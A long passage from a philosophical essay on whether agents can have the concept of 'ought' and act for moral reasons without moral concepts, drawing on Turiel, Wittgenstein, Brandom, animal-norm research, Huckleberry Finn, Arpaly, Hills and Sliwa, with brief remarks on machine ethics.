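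These results are strong evidence against Kohlberg's view, since a child who thought that "wrong" meant "punished" should have changed her mind about pushing once the teacher permitted it. Semler treats the ability to tell moral norms from conventional ones as one of the minimum requirements for having moral concepts.

But the test cannot show whether someone has any concept of "ought", because the experimenter starts by asking whether an act is wrong and then sorts the answers. A child who thinks wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only because the teacher forbids it is not making a moral judgement by Turiel's criteria. She still represents a standard as a standard, so she has a norm-representing concept.

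An aversion might also produce the answers that Turiel counts as moral. Nichols gave people a story in which Bill, a guest at a dinner party, spits in his glass of water before drinking it. They tended to say that this would not be all right even if the hosts had announced that anyone could spit, and those who were less easily disgusted were more willing to defer to the hosts. Nichols concluded that strong feeling gives some rules their independence from authority. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether Bill's behaviour had affected anyone badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 71% said it had, and that these people were more likely to condemn it whatever the hosts said. When Royzman's team measured sensitivity to disgust two weeks beforehand, they found no link between it and the judgements. The participants may therefore have been thinking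 about harm to the other guests. Still, we cannot tell from answers about spitting alone whether a person is reporting a standard or a strong dislike.

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, reported the study behind Stich's claim that judgements about serious harms can depend on authority. Earlier researchers had nearly always used schoolyard harms, even when testing murderers in prison. Kelly's team presented cases involving adults to 1,635 people online. Each participant read two versions of one story and said whether the act was OK in each. In six of the nine stories, the versions differed in whether an authority had prohibited the act.

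| Act | OK when not prohibited | OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

The figures are weaker evidence against Turiel than the gaps between the columns suggest. In four of the six cases, most people condemned the act even when nobody had prohibited it. A teacher who spanks a child against the law and her principal's orders has also disobeyed, so some of the difference may be disapproval of disobedience. In the military case, permission from superiors may lead people to think the abuse is useful training, so that they are judging different facts. Kelly and colleagues call the slavery result dramatic, but the share of respondents who accepted slavery was 11% for Greece and Rome and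 7% for the American South.

Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza also criticised the study's argument, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied to them in *On the Morality of Harm*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether Turiel's pattern of answers identifies moral judgements at all.

To have the concept of moral wrongness, a person plausibly needs to see that some acts could be wrong even though those in charge permit them. Most of the 58% who accepted the abuse of trainees would presumably say this about pushing a child off a swing. If having the concept also required treating every serious harm as wrong whatever the authorities allowed, the 58% would lack it, which is hard to believe.

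Southwood, in an article also called *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, suggests instead that whether a judgement is moral or conventional depends on the role that social practices play in grounding it, not on the form or content of the principle behind it. If the pyjamas are wrong because of what people at this school do, the judgement is conventional. This would fit the inferential account quite well, since it depends on what a person thinks makes the act wrong. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, shares Stich's doubt that moral judgement is a distinctive kind of judgement. If they are right, there may be no special concept of the moral "ought", but people could still have a concept of "ought" that they apply to swings and pyjamas alike.

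### Someone who is never moved by "ought"

Passing Turiel's test does not require caring about the answers. A hypothetical person, Carla, can say which acts are wrong, explain why, and apply her judgements to herself, but has never been moved by any of them. If the concept of "ought" is essentially a guide to action, it may seem that she doesn't have it.

Internalists hold that moral judgement motivates by itself, without a separate desire. Levy, in *What Makes Us Moral?*, finds something very odd in a person who sincerely agrees that we ought to give to charity but has no motivation to do it. He allows that a person may be too stingy to give, but thinks that accepting that she ought to must at least make her feel shame or guilt when she doesn't. Externalists hold that a judgement moves people only when it joins with a desire, such as the desire to do what is right, so they find nothing incoherent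 in a person who makes the judgement but has no motivation to act on it.

Internalists usually reply that Carla uses moral words only in an "inverted commas" sense, a phrase that goes back to R. M. Hare. When she calls theft wrong, she means that it is what other people call wrong. An anthropologist can be fluent in a community's taboos in just this way. But the reply does not seem to cover every version of Carla. She might think that everyone around her is mistaken, that eating meat is wrong though nobody in her town has ever said so, and then order the steak without a qualm. In that case she can't mean by "wrong" what her neighbours mean by it, since they would deny what she says. (Some philosophers cite psychopaths as real amoralists, though others deny that they make full moral judgements.)

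A weaker internalism is easier to defend. A man in a deep depression may know that he ought to phone his sister and feel no motivation to do it. Few people would say that he lost the concept when he became ill. So perhaps the concept requires only that such judgements normally move the people who make them, or that they once moved him. Carla has no such history. Still, she would be hard to understand if nobody had ever been moved by "ought", because there would be no practice of guiding conduct by it for her to stand outside. This ties the concept to motivation in a community but leaves open whether everyone who has the concept must be moved by it.

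### Rules that nobody consults

All the accounts so far look for something the agent thinks or says, but there is an old argument that grasping a norm cannot always take that form. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to add two. He writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1,000, and then continues with 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When his teacher protests, he answers that he was going on in the same way. The teacher could give a further rule for what "the same way" means, but the pupil could misunderstand that too.

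Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, put Wittgenstein's point as the claim that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. They apply it to machines: a programmer who adds "do not harm humans" to a machine's instructions must still settle what counts as harm, and any definition of harm will need interpreting in turn. The general argument is a regress:

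1. To follow a rule, an agent must have some grasp of what counts as applying it correctly.
2. Suppose that this grasp always consists in consulting another rule.
3. Then the agent must also grasp how to apply the second rule, which requires a third, and so on without end.
4. So no one could ever begin to follow a rule.
5. But people do follow rules, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

Wittgenstein concluded that people must be able to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp in what they do. Badea and Artus give an example from American football. Players invented the "flying wedge", in which the team linked arms in front of the ball carrier and charged. No rule forbade this, but it made the game dangerous and dull, and it was eventually outlawed. People evidently recognised that something was wrong with the tactic before any rule prohibited it.

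It does not follow that merely regular behaviour is enough. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom uses the regress to argue that not all norms are explicit rules, but he also argues that norms are not just regularities. Suppose Ana has left alone every wallet she has come across, and none held more than £200. Her record fits both "leave wallets alone" and "leave wallets alone unless they hold more than £200". If she takes the next wallet, which holds £300, she breaks the first pattern but keeps to the second, and nothing in her past behaviour makes this a mistake.

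Wilfrid Sellars had looked for a middle way between these extremes. A child can learn to say "red" in front of red things without first consulting a rule about the word. Her behaviour comes to match the rule because her parents correct her, and they know how people ought to use the word, so the match is not an accident. A learner's conduct can therefore have a pattern because of a norm that only her teachers have in mind. This explains how a child can get started, but not how her teachers came to grasp the norm. They learned from earlier teachers, but at some point people must have come to treat things as correct without being taught how.

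Brandom argues that a community can treat acts as correct or incorrect in practice, by approving and sanctioning them, before it has any words for this. He thinks "ought" comes later and lets people state, and so argue about, what they were already treating as correct. Critics object that sanctioning is just more behaviour, which fits as many patterns as Ana's record with wallets does. Brandom accepts that sanctions too can be correct or incorrect, so he never explains norms in non-normative terms. This is a failure only if one expected him to.

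The regress argument therefore shows only that an agent need not represent every norm it follows, not that it can have the concept of "ought" without representing any norms. Brandom himself distinguishes following norms in practice from having the concept.

### Spiders, apes and table manners

Some writers on animals think that a grasp of norms without explicit rules is common in other species. De Waal defines normativity as adherence to an ideal or standard. By this definition, even a spider's behavior is normative, because when her web tears she usually restores it to working order. He finds the same pattern in primate social life. After a fight, two male chimpanzees may sit apart in a tree for ten minutes until one holds out a hand and they embrace. High-ranking males also break up fights between others without favoring their friends.

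This evidence shows that many animals work to restore a state of affairs. But a thermostat also corrects departures from a set temperature, so if spiders meet the definition, thermostats seem to meet it too. De Waal admits that animals may do all this without normative judgement. He says it is unknown whether they feel any obligation, and claims only that they prefer certain social outcomes, much as people do.

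Andrews (2020) makes a more demanding proposal in *Naïve Normativity*, starting from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms. In that account, people follow a norm because they believe that others follow it and that others think people ought to. This requires beliefs about other people's beliefs, which rules out young children and perhaps all other animals. Andrews thinks that many human norms require less. For instance, how close people stand when they talk varies between cultures, and people may not notice that they have a norm about it until a stranger comes close enough for them to smell his breath.

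Andrews therefore describes animal social norms, which have three conditions: the community has a pattern of behaviour, individuals choose to conform to it, and they expect others to conform and to sanction those who don't. None of this requires an animal to represent a rule as a rule. These norms rest on what she calls naïve normativity, a set of four early capacities: identifying agents, telling one's own group from outsiders, learning the group's traditions from others, and responding to whether behaviour is appropriate. Babies show signs of some of these capacities very early. Seventeen-month-olds, for example, expect an adult who says "I'm a bem" to help another bem rather than an outsider. Andrews reviews evidence that great apes largely share these capacities, though she calls the case for norms in apes preliminary.

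One of her examples does not support her as well as she suggests. A Mapuche man preparing a traditional corn dish mixed wood ash into the corn, and when an anthropologist asked why, he said that it was their custom. He did not know that the ash releases niacin, which prevents a fatal disease, but he did know that there was a custom. His case shows that people can follow a norm without knowing its purpose, but not that they can follow one without representing it. Her example of the distance people keep in conversation is better, since most people have never put that norm into words.

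A harder problem is that an animal could conform to an enforced pattern without treating it as correct. Suppose the dominant male in a troop of monkeys bites any monkey that feeds before him. Each of the other monkeys chooses to wait, and expects the rest to wait and the male to bite any that don't. This seems to satisfy all three of Andrews's conditions. But the monkeys may be waiting only to avoid a bite, and the male may bite only because he wants the food. If he slept through a meal and another monkey ate first, perhaps none of them would think anything had gone wrong.

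De Waal describes a study in which low-ranking male macaques would not approach females while a dominant male watched from a transparent box. The low-ranking males mated freely once he was gone, and gave him unusually wide submissive grins when he came back. The experimenters took this as implicit recognition that the males had violated a social code. But the males might have been just as nervous if they had only learned to expect attacks from him. Studies of the "guilty look" in dogs are another reason for caution, since they found that the look was mostly a reaction to the owner's behavior.

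Andrews replies that, in an animal without language, the only available evidence that it thinks others ought to follow a rule is that it sanctions those who break it. If a sceptic won't accept this evidence, she argues, no animal could ever satisfy him. That is a fair complaint about method, and Singer made a similar one about Joyce and chimpanzees. But even if sanctioning is the only evidence of a thought, it need not be the thought itself. It would be stronger evidence if an animal sanctioned acts that did it no harm, accepted some punishments but protested at others, or corrected itself when no enforcer was near. Andrews herself says, in a blog post also called *Naïve normativity*, that following norms and expecting others to follow them need not make an animal a moral agent.

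### A member of Joyce's community

Mara is a neighbour of the carpenter whose saw was stolen, and she has started to lock her shed.

If having the concept of "ought" means reasoning with it, Mara lacks it, since she can't even wonder whether the thief should return the saw. She also lacks it by Gibbard's standard, though she may have internalized many norms, such as how close to stand when she talks to someone. The villagers can discuss what to do if the river floods, and everyone can say what they would like to happen, but they would begin to accept norms only if they held one another to their conclusions when somebody's wishes changed.

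Mara's strong motivation does not show that she has the concept of ought. Internalists ask whether a judgement moves her, and she makes no judgement of the relevant kind. Turiel's test is more likely to mislead. If a researcher asked Mara whether stealing would be all right with the village elder's permission, she might answer "No, I'd hate it just as much", and she would say the same about stealing in another country. A careless researcher could record this as a moral judgement, even though she never said that stealing was wrong.

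The accounts of Brandom, Andrews and de Waal don't require explicit rules, but only de Waal's definition counts Mara's village as normative. On Brandom's view, the village has no practice of treating theft as incorrect, and locking a shed treats it only as a risk. Mara also lacks a norm against theft in Andrews's sense, because the villagers behave alike only because they happen to want the same things, and nobody expects anyone to sanction a thief. The village meets de Waal's definition because its members try to restore harmony after the theft, but de Waal does not say that this involves a thought about right and wrong.

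None of these accounts supports the idea that kind dispositions alone amount to having the concept of "ought", but they disagree about what Mara would have to add. If her neighbours began to shun thieves and to expect one another to do so, the village could have a norm in Andrews's sense while Mara still could not think that the thief had done wrong. If Mara instead worked out the idea of a prohibition by herself and reasoned with it correctly, she would have the concept on the inferential account, even if no one in the village had enforced anything.

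## Acting for moral reasons without moral concepts

Mara has no concept of "ought", but she can still lend a carpenter her saw because he can't work without one. His need is also what makes lending it a good thing to do. So she seems to act for a moral reason, even though she can't think of it as one. Someone who doubts this will say she merely does what a moral reason favours, as she would if she lent the saw to make room in her shed.

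Much of the debate about whether this is possible concerns a fictional boy who has moral concepts but reaches the wrong conclusions with them.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience starts to trouble him. Everyone he grew up with regards slaves as property, so he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has done him no harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, and Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Then two men hunting runaway slaves ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and finally says the man is white. He goes back to the raft telling himself he has done wrong.

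Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, reads the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. By sympathy he means every kind of fellow-feeling, such as pity for a lonely person. Sympathy may lead a person to judge that he ought to help, but it is not itself a judgement. Bennett points out that all the reasons in the passage are on the side of conscience. Huck asks himself what Miss Watson ever did to him, but he never weighs the claims of friendship against hers, and he just feels sick when Jim calls out to him.

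Bennett is glad that sympathy wins here, but he doesn't trust it in every case. A mother will feel for her sick child who screams at the sight of the doctor, but she may still be wrong to keep the doctor away. Principles also help people behave well when they are too angry or depressed to feel much for anyone. Huck could have used his sympathy to correct his principles, for example by asking whether anyone can own a person. Instead, he gives up on morality and decides to do whatever is easiest at the time.

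Huck's case helps Mara only if he has a reason for protecting Jim, and Arpaly (2002) argues in *Moral Worth* that he does. Moral worth is the credit an agent deserves for a right act, given why she did it. In Arpaly's view, an agent earns it by acting for the reasons that make the act right, whether or not she believes that they make it right. Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself. They speak the same way and share the same superstitions, and at one point Huck is surprised to find himself apologising to Jim. He never reflects on this, but he is reluctant to turn Jim in largely because Jim is a person, which is also why turning him in would be wrong. Arpaly contrasts him with a Huck who spares Jim out of something like the fondness people have for animals with big eyes. That Huck would deserve no credit, because he wouldn't be acting for a reason.

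In her 2003 book, Arpaly insists that Huck does not believe at any level that he is doing right. According to Metapsychology's review of *Unprincipled Virtue*, she also takes such cases to show that it can be rational to act against one's own best judgement, which may rest on ignorance or bias. Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, defends the general thesis that an act has moral worth when the agent's reasons for doing it coincide with the reasons that morally justify it. She adds that her argument does not depend on reading Twain correctly, as long as we can imagine someone who acts rightly while sincerely believing that he is acting wrongly.

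Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, thinks that people who act for good reasons without believing that they are acting well are much rarer than philosophers suppose, and that Huck is not one of them. When Twain read the episode aloud on a tour in 1895, he added a line in which Huck can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. This Huck is confused, not sure that he is acting badly. Holton also argues that people like to think well of themselves, so someone who acts for a good reason will usually notice it. And sympathy tends to bring a moral belief with it, much as seeing a tree brings the belief that a tree is there. For example, when Twain was ten, he saw a man kill a slave with a lump of iron ore. He believed that the man had every right to do it, yet the killing seemed to him "somehow wrong", though he could not have explained why.

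Holton's doubts are a problem for anyone who treats Huck as a typical case, but less so for Mara. Young Twain already had the concept of wrongness, so his pity could turn into a belief that the killing was wrong. Mara's pity can't, because she can't form such a belief. If she acts for the carpenter's sake, she has no hidden moral judgement that she ought to have noticed.

### Wanting to do right and wanting what makes acts right

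Ben wants to do whatever is right, and he leaves the wallet because he thinks it is right to do so. Suppose Ana wants the owner to get his rent money back. Philosophers call Ben's motive *de dicto* concern for morality, because he wants to do what is right under that description. Ana's concern is *de re*, because she wants something that in fact makes the act right, whatever she calls it.

The two motives usually lead to the same behaviour, but Arpaly, in a later paper also called *Moral Worth*, describes a test that would tell them apart. Diana cares about doing right as such, and Deirdre cares directly about the things that make acts right. A clever teacher convinces both that morality requires something they have always, and rightly, refused to do. Diana starts doing it. Deirdre still refuses, and says she would rather be wrong than do it.

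Cases like Deirdre's can be ordinary. Arpaly imagines Ted, who thinks drinking is immoral and cheerfully admits he isn't a moral person. He cares about his friends' happiness, and when one of them is in crisis, he buys her a drink so she can relax and talk. Ted believes he is doing something wrong, but he does it for her good, which is what makes it right.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that a person who has only Diana's kind of motive has a "fetish". He was arguing against externalism, which allows for people like Carla. When a good person changes her mind about what is right, her motives normally change too. An externalist has to explain this change by a separate desire, most obviously a desire to do whatever is right. Smith objected that she would then care about her children's welfare only because caring about it was right, whereas good people care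 about their children directly.

Many philosophers have defended Diana's motive against Smith's charge. One good reply is that a person can care directly about honesty and kindness and also want to do what is right. If honesty and kindness conflict at a friend's deathbed, she may want to know which choice is right before she has any more specific wish. Smith's charge seems fair only against someone whose sole motive is the wish to do right. Even so, the charge makes it hard to treat Ana's direct concern as a poor substitute for Ben's motive.

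Another of Arpaly's examples shows that wanting to do right is not always enough for moral worth. Ron, an extremist, badly wants to kill Tamara. He refrains because he wants to do the right thing and believes that it is wrong to kill a fellow Jew, though not wrong to kill people in general. He does the right thing because he thinks it is right, but the fact that Tamara is a person is not among his reasons.

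Arpaly has a further argument against giving credit for both motives. If the wish to do right gives an act moral worth, she argues, then people who act on that wish but have honestly mistaken moral beliefs should escape blame, just as Eve escapes blame if she gives Sasha poison honestly believing it is a vitamin. But Eve gets no credit for helping him if she gives him a vitamin believing it is poison. So if moral mistakes work like factual ones, Huck gets no credit for helping Jim, because he thinks that helping him is wrong. Arpaly concludes that we have to choose between the two motives.

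The comparison with Eve is the weakest step in the argument. Huck knows what his lie will do for Jim, but Eve doesn't know that the pill will help Sasha, so its benefit can't be her reason for giving it to him. *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney 2023) looks at wrong acts as well as right ones and concludes that more than one kind of motivation can affect moral worth.

### Animals that respond to suffering

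In a 1964 experiment, rhesus monkeys could get food by pressing a lever. When they found that pressing it also gave another monkey an electric shock, they stopped, and some nearly starved. Fitzpatrick, in *Animal Morality*, notes that the monkeys may have wanted to spare the other monkey, or may only have been avoiding something unpleasant to themselves.

Mark Rowlands, in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), argues that some animals may act for moral reasons. As Fitzpatrick explains, Rowlands adapts a character from Dostoyevsky's *The Idiot*, Prince Myshkin. The suffering of others makes Myshkin feel compassion, and he acts to relieve their suffering. But he can't examine these feelings or ask whether they are the right ones to have. Rowlands therefore thinks it would make no sense to praise or blame Myshkin, and considers him a moral subject rather than a moral agent. A moral subject acts for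 moral reasons without being responsible for doing so. Any animal that resembles Myshkin in these respects is a moral subject too, and Rowlands leaves it to scientists to find out which animals do.

Part of his argument is that an emotion can represent a moral property if the property causes it in the right way, even if the creature is unaware of the connection. This claim may be stronger than he needs. Suffering and its badness always occur together, so it is hard to see why an animal's compassion should represent the badness as well as the suffering. But if the suffering is what makes helping right, an animal that helps because of the suffering already acts for a moral reason.

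Researchers disagree about how many species can grasp what another animal feels, but Susana Monsó argued in 2015 that an animal does not need this ability to act for moral reasons. In emotional contagion, one animal catches another's distress from its cries or face without forming any view about the other's mind. Monsó holds that on Rowlands's account even these feelings can count as moral. If so, the question of animal morality would remain open even if scientists discovered that monkeys know nothing about other minds.

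Whether an animal that catches another's distress is acting for a moral reason depends on what it then tries to do. Suppose the monkey at the lever could also pull down a shutter that hid the other monkey and muffled its cries. If it pulled the shutter and went back to feeding, its reason for stopping would have been its own discomfort, not the other monkey's pain. If it left both the shutter and the food alone, that would be some evidence for Monsó's reading. She may be right that the animal doesn't need to read minds, but its distress still has to make it care what happens to the other animal.

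Fitzpatrick thinks that writers on animal morality are often arguing about different questions. They agree on most of the data but disagree about what an animal must have to count as moral, and he finds two separate debates within this disagreement. Some writers analyse the ordinary concept of morality and test their definitions against intuitions about cases. Others look for a natural kind, which requires experiments. The argument from Myshkin looks like conceptual analysis. A laboratory result about contagion could not refute it, though it might show that no actual monkey resembles Myshkin.

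Fitzpatrick thinks the central debate is the one about natural kinds, and that it is largely a dispute about words. He would rather ask which mechanisms each species has. That seems sensible, but we would still need to ask whether the monkey in the shutter case is avoiding a noise or sparing its neighbour. The answer affects what the monkey will do next, whatever we call "moral".

### Acting on principle

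For the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, neither Myshkin nor the monkey comes close to morality. In her 2006 reply to de Waal, which Fitzpatrick quotes, she says that moral thought requires awareness of the grounds on which one acts "as grounds". Mara lends the carpenter her saw because she wants him to have one. A moral agent could step back from that wish and ask whether it really gives her a reason to act. Korsgaard considers this ability the essence of morality, and holds that an animal without it differs from us in kind, not just in degree.

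An agent who can't step back from her motives can't correct herself, as the mother with the screaming child needs to do. But it doesn't follow that Mara lends the saw for no reason. If acting for a reason always required judging that the reason was a good one, that judgement would need a reason of its own, and so on, as in the regress about rules. A Kantian can avoid the regress by requiring only that the agent be able to reflect. On that view, Mara and Ben might each lend a saw with the same thought about the carpenter's work, yet only Ben would be acting for a reason, because only he could have questioned that thought. Ben's unused ability may well make him more responsible than Mara, but it is hard to see how it could change what her reason was.

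Some Kantians try to show that Huck acts for moral reasons. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* (2026) traces his behaviour to an implicit commitment to Kant's principle of humanity, which forbids treating people merely as means. This would let a Kantian praise Huck. But if someone can hold a principle that his explicit beliefs contradict, it is harder to explain why a kind person with no explicit moral beliefs could not hold it too.

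### Is sympathy right only by accident?

Barbara Herman describes a person who, out of sympathy, helps someone struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum. The person with the load is a thief. On another night the same impulse would have helped an honest porter, so someone who acts from sympathy seems to do right only by luck. Herman therefore holds that a moral motive must include an interest in the rightness of the act. Sliwa (2016) goes further, requiring the agent both to want to do what is right and to know that her act is right. By this standard, Huck's lie to the slave hunters has no moral worth if he believes it is wrong, because knowing that an act is right requires believing that it is.

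One way to test the objection is to imagine Tomas, whose sympathy tracks harm very well. On 990 of 1,000 occasions when his choices could hurt someone, it leads him to do the right thing. On the other ten, it leads him to do something wrong, such as helping a thief or keeping a doctor away from a frightened child.

Tomas's 990 right acts are not accidents in the sense of being unlikely, but reliability alone doesn't earn him moral credit. Arpaly shows this with Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because an honest reputation is good for business. If the profit motive always produced fair prices, the grocer would be perfectly reliable and still deserve no credit, because profit is not what makes fair prices right. Tomas, by contrast, holds back because the act would hurt someone, which is also why it would be wrong.

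However, Viktor, who simply can't bear the sound of screaming, could match Tomas's score of 990, because people in pain usually scream. We could tell the two men apart by seeing how they respond to a victim who suffers in silence, or to children shrieking on a roller coaster. Similarly, we can't tell from the station cleaning robot's record with wallets which feature of a wallet stops it from binning one.

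Even Tomas does not respond to everything that matters. Sparing someone pain is right only if nothing more important counts against it, and he may not notice when something does. Arpaly imagines cheering up a sad student by telling him that somebody liked his work. This is true, but she would have said it even if it were false, so she avoids a paternalistic lie only by luck. She still thinks her kindness earns some credit, because kindness is connected with rightness in a way that profit is not. Tomas seems to deserve the same partial credit, which is perhaps a little less than someone who would have looked twice at the museum door deserves.

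Zoë Johnson King's version of the objection doesn't depend on failures like these. Holton reports her view as being that people do something accidentally if they have no idea that they are doing that kind of thing. He replies that to turn right, a cyclist first steers briefly to the left, so that the bicycle leans into the turn. Most cyclists don't know that they do this, yet they learned to do it and do it whenever they need to, so it isn't accidental. Johnson King could answer that the cyclist at least knows she is turning right. But Mara also knows that she is helping the carpenter, and lacks only the further thought that helping him is right.

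A wish to do right doesn't protect people from luck either. Ron has that wish, but Tamara is safe from him only because she happens to be Jewish. Sliwa's demand for knowledge excludes Ron, but knowledge can also depend on luck. If Ben had grown up in Huck's town, he would probably have believed what Huck believed about slaves. *One Desire Too Many* argues that the accident objection rests on a misunderstanding of how this sort of luck is related to moral worth, and that the objection therefore gives no reason to think that virtue includes a desire for rightness as such. The museum example shows that a sympathetic person needs to look out for more than distress, but it doesn't show that she was merely lucky on the nights when she helped the porter.

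### From Huck to Joyce's community

Huck has the concept of wrongness but misapplies it, whereas Joyce's people lack the concept altogether. So even if Arpaly is right about Huck, his case shows only that someone can act for a moral reason without judging that particular act to be right. His moral concepts may still influence him indirectly. He apologises to Jim before the slave hunters appear, for example, and an apology normally involves the thought that one has wronged somebody. Perhaps he could not have come to see Jim as he does without having learned to think about wronging people.

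The case for Mara needs a separate argument:

1. To act for a reason, an agent must act because of some consideration that she is aware of.
2. Many considerations that make acts right, such as that someone is in pain or needs a saw, have no moral concept in them.
3. An agent can be aware of such a consideration without having any moral concepts.
4. So an agent without moral concepts can act for a consideration that makes her act right.

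Korsgaard would reject the first step as too weak, and the reply is the point about Ben's unused ability. The second step is true only of some reasons. Mara can grasp that the carpenter needs his saw. It is different with the facts that the saw belongs to him, that she promised to return it, and that he deserves thanks for mending her roof, because ownership, promising and desert all seem to involve ideas about what people may do or owe. She can know that he expects the saw back and will be upset without it, and this will often lead her to return it. But if he has forgotten the saw and would never miss it, her sympathy would give her no reason to return it, though her promise still would.

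Mara is better placed than Huck in one respect. Arpaly's vitamin argument would deny Huck credit because he believes he is acting wrongly, but Mara has no belief about whether she is acting rightly or wrongly, so the argument doesn't apply to her. The Kantian objections do apply, but they concern how much credit she deserves and whether she is responsible for her actions. They don't show that the carpenter's need wasn't her reason for acting.

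Huckleberry Finn's case suggests that a person can act for a good reason with little understanding of why it is good. Huck protects Jim because Jim is a person, but it never occurs to him that slavery is wrong, and we can't tell from the episode whether he would have lied for a runaway he had never met.

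## What moral understanding is, and whether it needs the concept of wrongness

If Huck had understood why it was wrong to turn Jim in, he would also have known what to do about a runaway he had never met. The philosopher Alison Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, treats this kind of carrying over as part of what moral understanding is. On her account, to understand why an act is wrong is to have six abilities. Suppose that taking the wallet at the station is wrong because its owner needs the money. Someone who understands this can:

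1. follow the explanation when another person gives it;
2. give the explanation in her own words;
3. conclude from the owner's need that taking the wallet is wrong, or probably wrong;
4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, such as that of a busker who needs her violin to earn a living;
5. start from the bare information that taking the wallet is wrong, and find the right explanation;
6. do the same for the violin.

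Hills thinks each ability is necessary, and suspects that together they are sufficient, provided the act is wrong and the explanation is correct. The abilities that involve the violin are the hardest to fake, because anyone with a good memory could repeat what they had heard about wallets.

### Taking someone's word for it

Hills distinguishes understanding a moral truth from knowing it because someone told you. Her example is Eleanor, who eats meat. A friend who has thought about vegetarianism for years tells her that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel, and Eleanor believes her. If the friend is right, Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong and even knows why. But she has no idea what to say about fish, or about animals in better conditions, so Hills denies that she understands. Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills as saying that a virtuous person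 is her own moral compass and does not merely have access to one.

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa (2017) argues that Eleanor doesn't know enough. Her friend knows that farmers may crowd animals into filthy stalls, feed them badly or take away their young, and knows which of these things happen. Eleanor has only a vague idea of what the cruelty might be, so she learns less from the same sentence. On Sliwa's view, to understand why an act is wrong is to know enough about why it is wrong. How much is enough depends on the comparison. A ten-year-old may understand why theft is wrong compared with her little brother but not compared with a judge, just as we may call a drawer empty compared with one full of junk but not compared with a vacuum chamber.

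The philosopher Stephen Grimm has objected to views like this because a person can accept many true statements and still not understand. A pupil may believe every line of a proof because he trusts his teacher, yet fail to see why the theorem follows. Sliwa replies that accepting a sentence is not the same as learning what it expresses. If two people hear that a friend died of small cell carcinoma, the one who is a doctor can rule out other kinds of lung cancer, while the other can rule out little more than a car crash or a heart attack. This reply works well for Eleanor, who lacks facts about farms, but it is less convincing for the pupil, who has every line of the proof and can't see how they connect. Sliwa could say that he doesn't yet know the connections, but then this knowledge is very close to what Hills calls grasping.

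Hills also argues that someone can understand without knowing. Suppose a school hands out history textbooks, all but one wildly inaccurate, and a pupil happens to get the accurate one. She reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks the pupil understands why he was evil but doesn't know why, because she got the accurate book by luck. Sliwa answers that it sounds contradictory to say that someone understands why Stalin was evil but doesn't know why. Their disagreement matters little to whether moral understanding needs the concept of wrongness, because even on Hills's view the pupil believes that Stalin was evil.

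### Understanding without explanations

Sliwa also objects that Hills ties understanding too closely to reasoning. Sliwa imagines Julie, who is honest and kind, and who does the right thing in every situation because it strikes her as right. It strikes her that way because she responds to the features that make it right. When asked to explain, she shrugs and says that it's just the right thing to do. Her friends can still learn from her. One of them, who dreads meeting a quarrelsome relative at a family reunion, comes away from a talk with Julie knowing what to do, although Julie has only listened and asked questions. Conversely, Sliwa mentions philosophers who reason superbly about fairness but miss the gender inequality around them.

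Julie may be more articulate than Sliwa's argument allows. Her questions draw her friend's attention to the considerations that matter, which is a large part of explaining. But Sliwa has a second case, from George Orwell's account of an execution in Burma. When the prisoner stepped aside to avoid a puddle on the way to the gallows, Orwell suddenly saw how wrong it was to cut a life short. He did not reason his way to this insight, and it need not have made him better at reasoning.

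Sliwa concludes that moral understanding, as a capacity, is the ability to know right from wrong. Perception, imagination, emotion and reasoning can all contribute to it, in proportions that vary from person to person. She compares this ability with colour vision and perfect pitch, though it isn't tied to a single sense. In *Is moral understanding a kind of moral vision?*, Hills (2024) grants that the comparison with perception is promising.

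The disagreement affects what counts as evidence of understanding. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. All but one of those papers tested the models' verdicts, but only 48% asked for justifications. Hills would want the justifications, but a system like Julie might give poor ones and still know right from wrong.

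Even if Julie can explain little, she has the concept of rightness, since acts strike her as right. Sliwa says that moral knowledge "employs moral concepts", and her examples include knowing that an act is wrong, unfair, racist or kind. So Sliwa still requires moral concepts, though she doesn't require explanations. Joyce's villagers could have a word like "kind" for people who help others out of fondness. If that is all the concept of kindness involves, they could have a little moral knowledge without any idea of a prohibition. But if calling an act kind also implies that something counts in its favor whatever one happens to want, they could not have moral knowledge in this way.

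Wallach and Vallor (2020), in *Moral machines*, require far more than Hills or Sliwa do. They write that a moral agent must understand "in a holistic, integrated, and richly embodied sense, the fabric of moral life" (quoted in Semler). Engineers who try to align AI with human values tend to work with utility functions, goals and preferences, but Wallach and Vallor argue that none of these has ethical significance in itself. They think a very capable system will be reliably safe only if it embodies something like virtue.

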